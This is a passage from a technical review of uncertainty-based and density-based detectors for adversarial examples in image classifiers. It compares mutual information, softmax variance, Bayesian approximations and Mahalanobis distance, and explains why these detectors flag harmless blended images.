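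There is some evidence that mutual information stays low for ambiguous inputs in simple cases. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on a toy problem in which each input is a single number. The ensemble's predictive entropy was high both where the classes overlapped and in a gap with no training data, while mutual information was high only in the gap. Every network had high entropy where the classes overlapped, but in the gap some had high entropy and others low. A single network's entropy is therefore an unreliable sign that an input is unusual.

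This result depends on the models making the same prediction for the ambiguous digit. Suppose half of them predict (0.7, 0.3) and half predict (0.3, 0.7). The predictive entropy is still 0.693, but the expected entropy falls to 0.611 and the mutual information rises from 0 to 0.082. That is far below the pixel interpolation's 0.637, but stronger disagreement would narrow the gap.

Wimmer and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement between models can depend on how the models are sampled. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on rectangles increasingly close to square. For a deep ensemble, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty was roughly what they expected for ambiguous shapes. With a Laplace approximation, which samples models from a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network, most of the uncertainty appeared as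 mutual information. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites Tomov and colleagues, who found that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty did little better than chance once the data contained substantial ambiguity. The 0 in the table is therefore the ideal case, and a detector may still raise false alarms on ambiguous digits.

Wimmer and colleagues also argue that mutual information measures conflict more than a lack of knowledge. When a lack of knowledge about an image spreads the sampled models' probabilities for "1" evenly between 0 and 1, the mutual information is only about 0.19 nats, less than a third of its value for the pixel interpolation. It reaches its maximum, 0.693, when half the models assign probability 1 to one class and half assign probability 1 to the other.

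An attack that fools some models into confident errors gets a high mutual information score because the models' predictions conflict sharply. A strange image for which every model gives an uncertain and slightly different prediction gets a much lower score, even if it lies just as far from the manifold. Mutual information would therefore be an inconsistent measure of distance from the manifold even without errors in sampling the models.

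### Softmax variance as an approximation to mutual information

Smith and Gal describe softmax variance, the score in Feinman and colleagues' detector, as a somewhat ad hoc choice that works fairly well, and they explain its success by showing that it approximates mutual information. The derivation starts by writing out both entropies and grouping the terms by class:

I = Σ_c [ (1/T) Σ_t p_t(c) ln p_t(c) − p̄(c) ln p̄(c) ]

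The next step uses the first term of the Taylor series of the logarithm around 1, ln p ≈ p − 1. Multiplying by p gives p ln p ≈ p² − p, and substituting this in both places gives

I ≈ Σ_c [ (1/T) Σ_t p_t(c)² − p̄(c)² − (1/T) Σ_t p_t(c) + p̄(c) ]

The last two terms cancel, because p̄(c) is by definition the average of the p_t(c). What remains for each class is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is the variance:

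I ≈ Σ_c Var(c) = C·V

Softmax variance is therefore approximately the mutual information divided by the number of classes. Dividing every score by the same constant doesn't change a detector's AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

In the example, the variance summed over both classes is 2 × 0.240 = 0.480, about a quarter less than the exact mutual information of 0.637. The approximation replaces each entropy with the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes. For the averaged prediction this gives 0.5 instead of 0.693, and for each separate prediction it gives 0.020 instead of 0.056. The difference, 0.5 − 0.020, is 0.480. The error is this large because the approximation uses ln p ≈ p − 1, which is accurate only near p = 1. At p = 0.01, ln p is −4.61 but p − 1 is −0.99.

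*Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) replaces mutual information with the summed variance, citing the Taylor expansion as justification. Its detector has to solve an optimisation problem to choose how to randomise the network, and that problem is very hard to solve with mutual information as the measure.

Variance also has a justification that doesn't depend on the approximation. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and split its total variance exactly into two parts:

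p̄(c)(1 − p̄(c)) = (1/T) Σ_t p_t(c)(1 − p_t(c)) + Var(c)

For each class of the pixel interpolation, this gives 0.25 = 0.0099 + 0.2401. The first term on the right corresponds to expected entropy and the second to mutual information. Both mutual information and variance measure how much knowing which model was correct would improve predictions of the label, on average. Mutual information measures this improvement in log loss, the usual penalty in training classifiers, while variance measures it in squared error. The variance of 0.480 and the mutual information of 0.637 therefore differ because they use different penalties for a wrong prediction, not because one is a poor approximation of the other.

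Mutual information and variance can still rank images differently. If half the models give "1" a probability of 0.50 and half give it 0.60, the summed variance is 0.005. It is the same if the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.99, because the difference between them is still 0.10. The mutual information, however, is about 0.005 in the first case and 0.026 in the second. It is higher in the second case because it uses logarithms, which depend on ratios, and the two halves' probabilities for "7" differ by a factor of eleven (0.11 and 0.01).

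Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, correct for this by expanding the entropy around the average prediction instead of expanding the logarithm around 1. Their approximation is

I ≈ ½ Σ_c Var(c) / p̄(c)

Dividing by p̄(c) gives more weight to disagreement about unlikely classes. Without this weight, such disagreement barely affects the score, because the variance of a probability can't exceed p̄(1 − p̄), which is about 0.01 for a class with an average probability of 0.01. For the pair 0.89 and 0.99, the weighted formula gives 0.022, much closer to the exact 0.026 than the unweighted 0.005. For the pixel interpolation it gives 0.480 again, because both averages are 0.5 and each variance is multiplied by 1.

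The weighted formula can also be inaccurate. Suppose an attack fools one model in ten, so that nine output (0.99, 0.01) and one outputs (0.01, 0.99). The exact mutual information is 0.286, but the weighted formula gives 0.449. The summed variance is 0.173. Toure and Stephens flag such cases with an indicator based on how lopsided the distribution of each class probability is. They consider the approximation unreliable for a class when the indicator exceeds 0.3, and here it is about 2.4 for the wrong class.

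Extreme cases like this seem to matter little for the ranking of ordinary images. On 7,948 photographs of retinas, Toure and Stephens found a rank correlation of 0.998 between the weighted formula and exact mutual information, where 1 means an identical order. They also trained networks on Fashion-MNIST and tested how well each score picked out images of handwritten Japanese characters. The AUC was 0.724 for mutual information, 0.710 for the summed variance and 0.735 for the weighted formula. In a similar test by Sale and colleagues with ensembles of five networks, the AUC was 0.969 for mutual information and 0.959 for variance. When they trained on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the AUCs were 0.760 and 0.761.

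Neither test included attacks, but the results support Smith and Gal's explanation of why a detector based on variance performs much like one based on mutual information. The two scores also fail on the same inputs. Both are 0 whenever all the models agree, so they miss an attack that fools every model equally. Each score also has the same value for the pixel interpolation as for the half-successful attack. Replacing one score with the other may change the AUC slightly but can't remove these errors.

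### Why a confident attack gets a low score

Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. The expected entropy E is an average of entropies, none of which can be negative, so subtracting it from the predictive entropy can't produce a larger number. The Kullback–Leibler divergences in the alternative formula can't be negative either, so

0 ≤ I ≤ H(p̄)

If the averaged prediction has low entropy, mutual information must also be low, no matter how far the image is from the manifold. As Smith and Gal point out, an attack that makes the model confident therefore limits both scores.

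Gal and Smith define an adversarial example as a small change that takes an image from a confident prediction of one class to a confident prediction of another, and they suggest 0.9 as a reasonable threshold for confidence. With two classes, an averaged prediction of (0.1, 0.9) has an entropy of 0.325. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so every attack that meets the definition has a mutual information of at most 0.325, while the pixel interpolation scores 0.637. Any threshold low enough to catch such an attack also flags the pixel interpolation.

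The next table shows the scores as an attack fools more of the models. Each model assigns probability 0.99 to its top class, so the expected entropy stays at 0.056.

| Share of models fooled | Average probability of the wrong class | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.108 | 0.342 | 0.286 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| 90% | 0.892 | 0.342 | 0.286 |
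| 100% | 0.990 | 0.056 | 0 |

Both scores peak when the attack has fooled half the models. The two classes are then tied, so the attack has only just begun to change the answer. As it fools more models, the wrong answer's lead grows and both scores fall, so mutual information most easily detects the attacks that barely work.

The number of samples also matters near the end of this path. Suppose each dropout pass independently has a 90% chance of giving the wrong answer. With five passes, all will be wrong 59% of the time, and the measured mutual information will then be 0. With the 20 passes that Smith and Gal used on photographs of cats and dogs, this happens 12% of the time. Wimmer and colleagues similarly point out that deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members and so tend to miss the less common predictions.

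An attacker doesn't need to know about the detector to benefit from this. A targeted attack raises the probability of a chosen wrong class, which lowers the total probability of the others because the probabilities add up to 1. Entropy falls towards 0 as the target's probability approaches 1. Smith and Gal extend the argument to untargeted attacks, which lower the probability of the current class. This works with two classes, because lowering one probability raises the other. With ten classes, however, an attack could reduce the current class's probability to 0 and leave the other nine equally likely, giving an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. Lower entropy is therefore a tendency for untargeted attacks that has to be checked by experiment.

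The effect was very strong in Smith and Gal's experiment on cats and dogs, which has only two classes. Against one iterative attack, predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout had an AUC of 0.07, so attacked photographs nearly always had lower entropy than the harmless ones. Mutual information had an AUC of 0.73 against the same attack. An image's mutual information can't exceed its entropy, but an image with lower entropy than another can still have higher mutual information. For example, if every model gives an ordinary but difficult photograph probabilities of (0.7, 0.3), its entropy is 0.611 and its mutual information is 0. An attack that fools nine models in ten has a lower entropy, 0.342, but a higher mutual information, 0.286. Smith and Gal suggest that this dataset contains many photographs that are ambiguous to the model.

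The drop in entropy also occurs in tasks with many classes. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions such as "This is a photo of a dog". They attacked it on 16 image datasets with three methods, changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range. Average accuracy fell from 64% to between 0.5% and 4%, depending on the method. Under all three attacks, predictive entropy fell on most of the datasets. On those datasets, a detector that flagged high entropy would therefore tend to rank clean pictures as more suspicious than attacked ones.

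These attacks were designed to cause errors, not to evade a detector, so the lower entropy was a side effect. Lu and colleagues reduced this effect by fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images with a penalty for distorted uncertainty, although average accuracy on clean images dropped to 54%. Their experiments used CLIP as a single network, so they don't show how mutual information would change. An attack may make one network confident while other sampled networks resist it, and the average of their predictions could then have high entropy. The limit on mutual information is low only when the attack makes the averaged prediction confident too.

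## Uncertainty measured between two images, and what approximate models miss

The two-class example used invented predictions. Smith and Gal measured a real dropout network's uncertainty on images between two classes, which they made by turning one MNIST digit into another in small steps.

### From one digit to another

Two paths connected the digits, one made by interpolating pixels and the other by interpolating in latent space. Predictive entropy was high on both paths wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the latent path but had a clear peak on the pixel path.

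Smith and Gal attribute the difference to the training data, which contain images like the latent interpolations but nothing like a double exposure.

One pair of digits might be unrepresentative, so they also examined the halfway images between 3,000 randomly chosen test digits of different classes. The distribution of mutual information was very different for the latent and pixel versions, while entropy did not distinguish them. They plotted these distributions but gave no AUC or error rate. The experiment therefore shows that mutual information differs between the two kinds of image, but not how often a threshold on it would misclassify one.

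Smith and Gal's plots show that mutual information increases on pixel interpolations but not on latent interpolations. However, after deriving the link between variance and mutual information, they write that mutual information increases far from the image manifold "and not on image interpolations", which is true only of latent interpolations. Elsewhere in the paper, they give image interpolations as an example of harmless off-manifold images. Someone who relied on the quoted sentence alone would expect a detector based on mutual information to let double exposures through, but it tends to flag them.

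### A repetition on postal digits

*Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dayton, Schizas and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on pixel interpolations only. The test used USPS, a collection of 9,298 digits scanned from mail, each 16 by 16 pixels. For each weight in the last layers, the networks learn a mean and a spread instead of a single value. They make several predictions for an image, drawing those weights at random each time.

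The comparison covers three versions of the network. The plain one has ordinary convolutional layers. The topological one ties its image filters to points on a circle, a pattern that earlier research had found in small patches of natural images. The third is the topological network trained with an added penalty for giving similar images different outputs.

The experiment used 10 blends for each of the 45 pairs of different digits, ranging from almost entirely one image to almost entirely the other, and measured predictive entropy and mutual information on each blend. Averaged over all pairs, both scores were highest near the middle and lowest near the original digits. This difference was greatest for the variant with the penalty.

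Dayton and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one for their purpose. They wanted to know whether uncertainty increases when an image leaves the learned manifold, and high uncertainty on a blended image is a useful warning not to trust the label. For an attack detector, however, the same peak is a false alarm. The variant with the penalty may even be the worst of the three for this use, because its low scores on ordinary digits would allow a lower threshold and its high scores on blends would put more of them above it.

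The test can't show which measure is better for detection. Entropy and mutual information both rose, as they should on pixel interpolations, and the test included no latent interpolations, on which they might have differed. Averaging over 45 pairs could also hide pairs with a small peak or none.

### Comparing blends with attacks

Neither Smith and Gal nor Dayton and colleagues scored interpolations and attacks in the same test. Their curves show that mutual information rises on pixel blends, but not whether it rises as much as on attacks, and a detector's error rate depends on how the two compare.

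The path an image follows during an attack provides some indirect evidence. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes a small test that gradually strengthened an iterative attack on a single image. Entropy and estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty all rose, came close to their maximum at about the strength where the label changed, and fell as the network became confident in the wrong class. The invented example produced the same rise and fall as more models were fooled, and the pattern also resembles the curve along a pixel interpolation.

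An interpolation path ends at a real digit of the second class, where low uncertainty is correct, but an attack path ends at an image that still looks like the original digit, where low uncertainty is a mistake. If real images generally follow these curves, a threshold that flags an attack as it changes the label will also flag blends near the middle of a pixel path, and a strong attack can have lower uncertainty than either.

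Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022) come closer to a direct comparison in *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, though they did not test interpolated images. They tested six kinds of model, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, on both attacks and harmless unusual inputs. For MNIST, the unusual inputs were Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing. They made the attacks on a stand-in network that imitated the target's predictions.

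Besides the two entropies, they measured disagreement among the sampled models by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence over pairs of models, a measure closely related to mutual information. The results depended on the shape of the data. In one artificial dataset, whose points filled a region of the plane, attacks ended up near the boundary between the classes. Expected entropy was better at detecting these attacks, while disagreement was better at detecting points far from the data. In principle, one could use the two scores together to tell attacks from other unusual inputs.

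When the data instead lay along a line, like a thin manifold, this difference largely disappeared. Attacks and unusual inputs both tended to fall off the line, and disagreement and predictive entropy were generally the better signals for both. Penrod and colleagues expect natural images to behave like the thin manifold, and they regard a score that responds to both kinds of input as useful. It would be much less useful for flagging attacks while letting other unusual inputs through. The evidence for this pattern comes mainly from artificial two-dimensional data, and a picture of a shoe is a more obvious outlier among digits than a blend of two digits is.

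### Holes in the uncertainty map

The argument for mutual information assumes that the sampled networks disagree away from the training data. Smith and Gal checked this using an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space. They decoded points from across that space into images, passed each image through the dropout network, and shaded each point on a map by the network's uncertainty.

Close to the training digits, the map matched the interpolation experiments. Mutual information was low, even along the borders between clusters of different digits, where entropy was high. Farther away, both scores should have been high everywhere, since the decoded images no longer resembled digits. Instead, the map had "holes", regions where the images were nonsense but the network was very confident. The meaningless shape that the network labelled a 2 is typical. In other large regions far from the data,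 entropy was high but mutual information was low, because the sampled networks were all uncertain in much the same way.

In their explanation, the many weight settings that fit the training images well may form separate groups. Dropout approximates the Bayesian ideal using variational inference, which replaces the full range of plausible weights with a simpler distribution. The fitting procedure penalises this distribution heavily for including weights that fit the data badly, but only lightly for leaving out weights that fit well, so the distribution tends to cover only one group. Networks from that group can make the same confident prediction about a nonsense image even if a network from another group would contradict them.

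This suggests training several dropout networks from different random starts and pooling their predictions. On the map, even a small ensemble of this kind appears to remove some of the holes. Smith and Gal warn that the ensemble may not approximate well. A good approximation would require the groups to be about equally plausible and training to reach each about equally often.

Gal and Smith compared dropout with a much more accurate method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC samples weights from the full Bayesian distribution rather than a simplified version, but it is too slow for large networks. The two methods' estimates of mutual information were correlated on MNIST. But in the holes, dropout's estimate was zero while HMC's was not.

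The holes are also easy for an attacker to exploit. Gal and Smith devised an attack that lays a grid over the two-dimensional latent space, measures the network's uncertainty at each point, and decodes the low-uncertainty points farthest from any training image. The attack doesn't need the network's weights. It produced nonsense images with a class probability above 0.9 in 76% of attempts, compared with 60% for a standard attack that uses the weights, although they generated only 15 images.

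Ensembles also helped against more ordinary attacks. A strong iterative attack changed the label of 37% of MNIST digits for a single dropout network and 26% for an ensemble of four. An ensemble of networks without dropout had larger gaps in its uncertainty than the dropout ensemble, so different random starts alone did not remove the gaps.

### Straight lines between clusters of data

A pixel interpolation follows a straight line through the space of possible images. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that some approximate methods can't assign much more uncertainty to points along such a line than to its ends. The networks they study predict a number rather than a class, and the uncertainty is the variance of that number across sampled networks. If the training data form two separate clusters, a good model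 should be confident near each cluster and less confident in the gap between them.

Consider a dropout network with one hidden layer of units between its input and its output. The network computes

f(x) = Σ_i w_i ψ(a_i(x)) + b

Here a_i(x) is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, ψ replaces negative numbers with 0, and w_i is the weight from unit i to the output. Dropout switches each unit off independently of the others, so the variances of the separate terms simply add up:

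Var f(x) = Σ_i Var(w_i) ψ(a_i(x))² + Var(b)

Along a straight line, a_i(x) changes at a constant rate, so the square of ψ(a_i(x)) is 0 on one side of some point and curves upward on the other. A function of this shape is convex, which means that between any two points it never rises above the straight line joining its values there. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance anywhere between two inputs is at most the larger of the variances at those inputs. If two images have variances of 0.01 and 0.04, no pixel blend of them can have a variance above 0.04.

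This limit follows from the form of the approximation, so a different optimiser or more data can't remove it. The proof assumes that dropout is not applied to the inputs. Foong and colleagues prove a more limited bound for networks that also drop inputs.

They prove a similar result for the mean-field approximation, which gives each weight its own independent bell-shaped distribution. Dayton and colleagues use this approximation in the last layers of their networks. For a network with one hidden layer, the variance at certain points between two inputs is at most the sum of the variances at those inputs. The bound covers only some lines, such as those through the origin, and only points closer to the origin than either input. In the numerical example, the bound would be 0.05.

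Adding a second hidden layer removes both limits in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that, under either approximation, networks with two hidden layers can match any continuous pattern of averages and variances over a bounded region as closely as one likes. For the mean-field case, they build a network in which one unit carries the desired average and another carries the square root of the desired variance. Multiplying the second unit's output by a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1 produces the right variance without changing the average. The result fails if dropout also removes inputs, because then no network, however deep, can be confident at two points for which it makes very different predictions.

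Training may not find a suitable network even if one exists. To test this, researchers placed 300 points along a line through two clusters of data and measured how overconfident each method was at each point. They divided the standard deviation from exact inference, which is possible for an infinitely wide network, by the standard deviation from the approximation. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 10 means the approximation's error bars are ten times too narrow. Dropout and mean-field networks often had ratios of about 10 between the clusters, but were somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Adding layers did not help. HMC agreed closely with exact inference for one and two hidden layers, which suggests that the approximations caused the errors.

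Similar failures occurred when the inputs had five dimensions instead of two. In another experiment, Foong and colleagues started with networks that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, and training removed it. The training objective is therefore at least partly responsible for the failures.

Another experiment used a dataset of 11,934 measurements with 14 inputs each. Each method used its own uncertainty to choose which measurements to learn from next. Exact inference reduced its error to 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the measurements were chosen at random. A dropout network with one hidden layer had a higher error with its own choices (0.69) than with random ones (0.22), and it failed to sample many of the clusters in the data.

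An earlier workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019), explains the mean-field failure more intuitively. To fit the data at both ends and still vary in the middle, a network must offset a change in one weight with changes in others. Independent weights can't do this, so any variation added in the middle also spoils the fit at the ends. Foong, Li and colleagues sorted real datasets by one input at a time, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. On two of the datasets, mean-field networks failed about as badly as ordinary non-Bayesian networks. The linearised Laplace approximation, which tracks dependencies between weights, avoided such failures. But the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of weights, which limits it to small networks.

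### Why double exposures can still raise the score

These results do not necessarily conflict with the peaks that Smith and Gal found on pixel interpolations using dropout networks, and that Dayton and colleagues found using mean-field networks. Both groups worked with classifiers, and the softmax can produce a peak in mutual information even when the variance of the raw scores does not change.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes 3s from 7s, and call its raw score for "3" minus its raw score for "7" the gap. The probability of "3" is then 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). Suppose also that the gap is 2 above the average in half of the sampled models and 2 below it in the other half.

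| Image | Average gap | Gaps in the two halves | Probability of "3" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 3 | 8 | 10 and 6 | 0.99995 and 0.998 | 0.001 |
| Halfway blend, same spread | 0 | 2 and −2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.328 |
| Halfway blend, three times the spread | 0 | 6 and −6 | 0.998 and 0.002 | 0.676 |

The first two rows have the same variance in their raw scores, but mutual information is several hundred times higher for the blend. For the clear 3, both halves are so far from a tie that a difference of 4 in the gap hardly affects the probabilities, while for the blend the same difference changes the prediction. A dropout network that is overconfident between classes could therefore still raise false alarms on blended images.

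This effect alone can't explain the results on latent interpolations. The average gap is also near 0 for a digit halfway between a 3 and a 7 in latent space, so the same spread would produce the same peak in mutual information. Smith and Gal saw no such peak, which suggests that the raw scores of their sampled networks varied less on latent interpolations than on double exposures.

The last row of the table shows what might happen with a more accurate approximation. If the dropout network's raw scores vary too little off the manifold, correcting the error widens their spread and raises the blend's mutual information, here from 0.328 to 0.676. The same correction could also raise the mutual information of an attacked image for which it is currently only slightly elevated.

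### An idealised model with no holes

By contrast, the idealised Bayesian model in the theorem of Gal and Smith is uncertain everywhere far from the data, and so has no adversarial examples. Their proof is for two classes and assumes that no training image carries both labels. Besides small changes that lead from one confident label to another, it covers images far from all the training data that a model labels confidently. The model must meet two conditions:

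- It classifies every training image with probability 1 and gives the same output after any change that preserves the label. For the purposes of the proof, all such altered versions then count as training images too.
- Its mutual information exceeds a fixed level everywhere outside small regions around these training images.

If a confident prediction is again one with a probability above 0.9, the level in the second condition is 0.325 nats, the entropy of (0.9, 0.1). The proof then has four steps:

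1. The model's output changes continuously with the image. Around each training image there is therefore a ball, a region of all images within some distance of it, in which the model stays confident in the correct label.
2. Any image outside all the balls has a mutual information above 0.325, by the second condition.
3. Predictive entropy is never lower than mutual information, so it is also above 0.325. With two classes, this means that both probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the model is not confident.
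4. Every possible image is either inside a ball, where the model gives the correct label, or outside all of them, where it gives no confident label. Neither kind can be adversarial.

The proof applies to any image outside the balls, however it was made. If a double exposure of a 3 and a 7 lies outside them, its mutual information must exceed 0.325, just like an attacked image's, so a detector with its threshold at that level would flag both. The property that protects the idealised model from confident errors therefore also guarantees false alarms on harmless off-manifold images.

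A latent interpolation that is truly halfway between a 1 and a 7 breaks the assumption that the data are unambiguous. Gal and Smith note that one could relax this assumption by using mutual information instead of entropy. The interpolation experiments suggest that a detector based on mutual information could accept such a digit.

The condition about label-preserving changes matters because, without it, a model could satisfy the other condition by being uncertain about everything except exact copies of its training images. Such a model would never make a confident error, but it would be useless. Gal and Smith acknowledge a milder version of this problem, in which a network that does not account for some harmless variation, such as a shift in position, may reject ordinary images. They argue that convolutional networks tend to have low uncertainty on new images from the same source as their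 training data, so in practice they seem to capture enough of these variations.

It is less clear that exact Bayesian inference would satisfy the condition about uncertainty. Gal and Smith acknowledge that the architecture matters and that some models may become uncertain too slowly, or not at all, away from the data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) gives stronger grounds for doubt, because in its experiments exact inference in infinitely wide networks with common architectures did not necessarily lead to high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. The outcome depends on the model's prior, which sets how plausible each function is before any data is observed. The paper also argues that generalising well trades off against being uncertain on unfamiliar data, because generalising means making confident predictions about new inputs. Even the correct Bayesian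 answer, with no approximation error, may therefore be overconfident in places.

### Attacks and noise under better inference

Gal and Smith tested how close HMC comes to the ideal, using their synthetic images of 0s, 1s and 4s, whose probability density is known. They decoded a grid of points from the latent space into images and measured the mutual information of each. Mutual information was strongly correlated with the density, with rarer images scoring higher, so in this setting it was a good indirect measure of how unusual an image was.

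They then attacked the HMC network and an ordinary network with a strong iterative method. As a control, they added random noise with the same maximum change per pixel.

| Maximum change | Network | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Average entropy, attack | Average entropy, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
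| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |

HMC made the network much harder to fool. At the larger size, it also solved the problem of confident errors, raising the average entropy of attacked images from 0.03 to 0.59. But it raised the entropy of noisy images almost as much, from 0.08 to 0.53. At the smaller size, the entropy of attacked images hardly changed, while that of noisy images rose from 0.06 to 0.33, so the two averages were closer together than they were for the ordinary network.

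These figures are average predictive entropies on a simple three-class task, so they don't give the false alarm rate of a detector based on mutual information. They also involve noise rather than interpolations. Still, noisy images are harmless and off-manifold, like double exposures, and better inference made the network more uncertain about them as well as about attacks.

Gal and Smith got a more encouraging result when they followed the set-up of the earlier cats-and-dogs test with an ensemble of five dropout networks. The ensemble increased the AUC of mutual information from 0.63 to 0.77. It evidently raised the scores of attacked photographs relative to the ordinary and noisy ones, but the result doesn't show how it affected the scores of double exposures.

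Researchers also disagree about the extent to which better inference helps against attacks. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites work on the two-spheres problem in which adversarial examples for HMC networks tended to have high uncertainty. But in *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues found that fairly simple attacks defeated every Bayesian network they trained, including those trained with HMC. Uncertainty-based detection failed even against attacks designed only to cause errors. They also found mistakes in the code behind several earlier claims of robustness, and they reject Smith and Gal's positive results on cats and dogs.

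The method of attack may explain part of the conflict over HMC. Feng and colleagues argue that an attack on a randomised network should target the error of its averaged prediction, and that averaging the gradients of separate samples is usually weaker. Gal and Smith drew a new sample of the weights for each gradient, so their attack may have understated how easy the HMC network is to fool. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) reports tests in which measures of epistemic uncertainty were worse at detecting attacks than measures of total or aleatoric uncertainty, contrary to what the manifold argument predicts.

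A better approximation should still make the network more uncertain in these holes, and so flag more of the attacks that currently succeed by landing there, along with more pixel interpolations. The increase in false alarms on interpolations may be more dependable than the increase in detected attacks, because an attacker can search for the remaining holes, whereas interpolations aren't chosen to land in them.

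## Distance and density measures, and a comparison of sixteen detectors

Unlike entropy, mutual information and softmax variance, distance and density measures compare an image with the training images. They usually compare features, the numbers that the units in a hidden layer produce for each image. They could therefore separate a clean 7 from an attacked 1 even if every sampled model confidently labels both "7". Most also need only one trained network and one pass per image.

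### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues used kernel density alongside softmax variance. Let φ(x) be the features of image x in the last hidden layer, and let t be the class that the network predicts for x. The score is a sum over the training images x_i of class t:

K(x) = Σ_i exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²)

With σ = 1, a training image at a distance of 1 adds 0.37 to the sum, while one at a distance of 3 adds only 0.0001. The score is therefore roughly a count of near neighbours, and a detector flags images with a low count. If σ is too small, ordinary test images that fall in gaps between the training images look rare, and if it is too large, the estimate blurs real differences.

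Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through an iterative attack. Density relative to the true class fell while density relative to the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the predicted label changed. They expect an attacked image to leave its own class's region and approach the wrong class's without quite reaching it, so its density should be low. They acknowledge that the method may miss an attack that ends very near the wrong class.

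A pixel interpolation should also have a low density, because no training image resembles it. A latent interpolation should have a fairly normal density if the training data include similar in-between digits, and a lower density if they don't.

Feinman and colleagues also compared each attacked image with a copy of the original to which they had added random noise about as large as the attack's changes. The table shows how often the attacked image looked more suspicious than the noisy copy.

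| Attack | Lower density, MNIST | Lower density, CIFAR-10 | Higher variance, MNIST | Higher variance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 90.0% | 69.6% | 79.5% | 68.2% |
| Iterative, stopped once the label changes | 98.7% | 76.8% | 99.5% | 83.3% |
| Iterative, continued well past that point | 86.7% | 99.1% | 35.6% | 3.6% |

The last row shows the advantage of density. Continuing the attack makes the network confident in the wrong class, so the variance falls, but the features still look unusual. But each comparison is between two versions of the same picture. A detector has to apply one threshold to different pictures, which is harder because ordinary pictures also vary in density.

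### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats all directions in feature space alike. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take into account that features vary more in some directions than in others. Their basic method has three steps:

1. Average the features of the training images in each class c to get its centre, μ_c.
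2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how widely features spread around their class centres in each direction.
3. For a new image with features f(x), compute (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) for every class and keep the smallest value.

This value is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary.

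In this invented example, a network has two features. The 1s centre on (−4, 0) and the 7s on (4, 0). The vertical variance is 0.25. The horizontal variance is 4 if the training data include many digits between a 1 and a 7, and 0.25 if they don't. The attack starts from a 1 and ends a little to one side of the 7s.

| Input | Features | Ordinary distance to nearest centre | Squared Mahalanobis distance, ambiguous digits in training | Squared Mahalanobis distance, no ambiguous digits in training |
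|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | (−4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent interpolation | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Pixel interpolation | (0, 2) | 4.5 | 20 | 80 |
| Attack | (4, 2) | 2 | 16 | 16 |

Ordinary distance ranks the latent interpolation as more unusual than the attack. Mahalanobis distance reverses this order, but only if the training data include ambiguous digits. The pixel interpolation has the highest score in all three columns, so any threshold that flags the attack also flags the pixel interpolation. An attack that ended at (4, 0.1) would have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.04 and would escape detection.

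Lee and colleagues tested the method on both attacks and unfamiliar images. With a threshold that let through 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, it detected 95.8% of the images from one strong attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method. With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, its AUC was 0.939. This rose to 0.991 when they combined scores from several layers and slightly adjusted each image before scoring it.

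They present it as a strength that one score detects both kinds of input, but a detector that should flag only attacks would wrongly flag the harmless house numbers too.

Mukhoti and colleagues object that the method needs these additions, and tuning with unfamiliar images, to get competitive results. Lee and colleagues say that they can tune it on training images alone without losing performance. They also say that a version tuned on a simple one-step attack detects more complex attacks.

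### Surprise and reconstruction error

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, developed similar measures for software testing. They wanted to choose test images that differ from the training data but are still relevant to the task. Their likelihood-based surprise is the negative logarithm of a kernel density, so it should respond to interpolations and attacks much as Feinman and colleagues' score does. A later version replaces the density with the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class.

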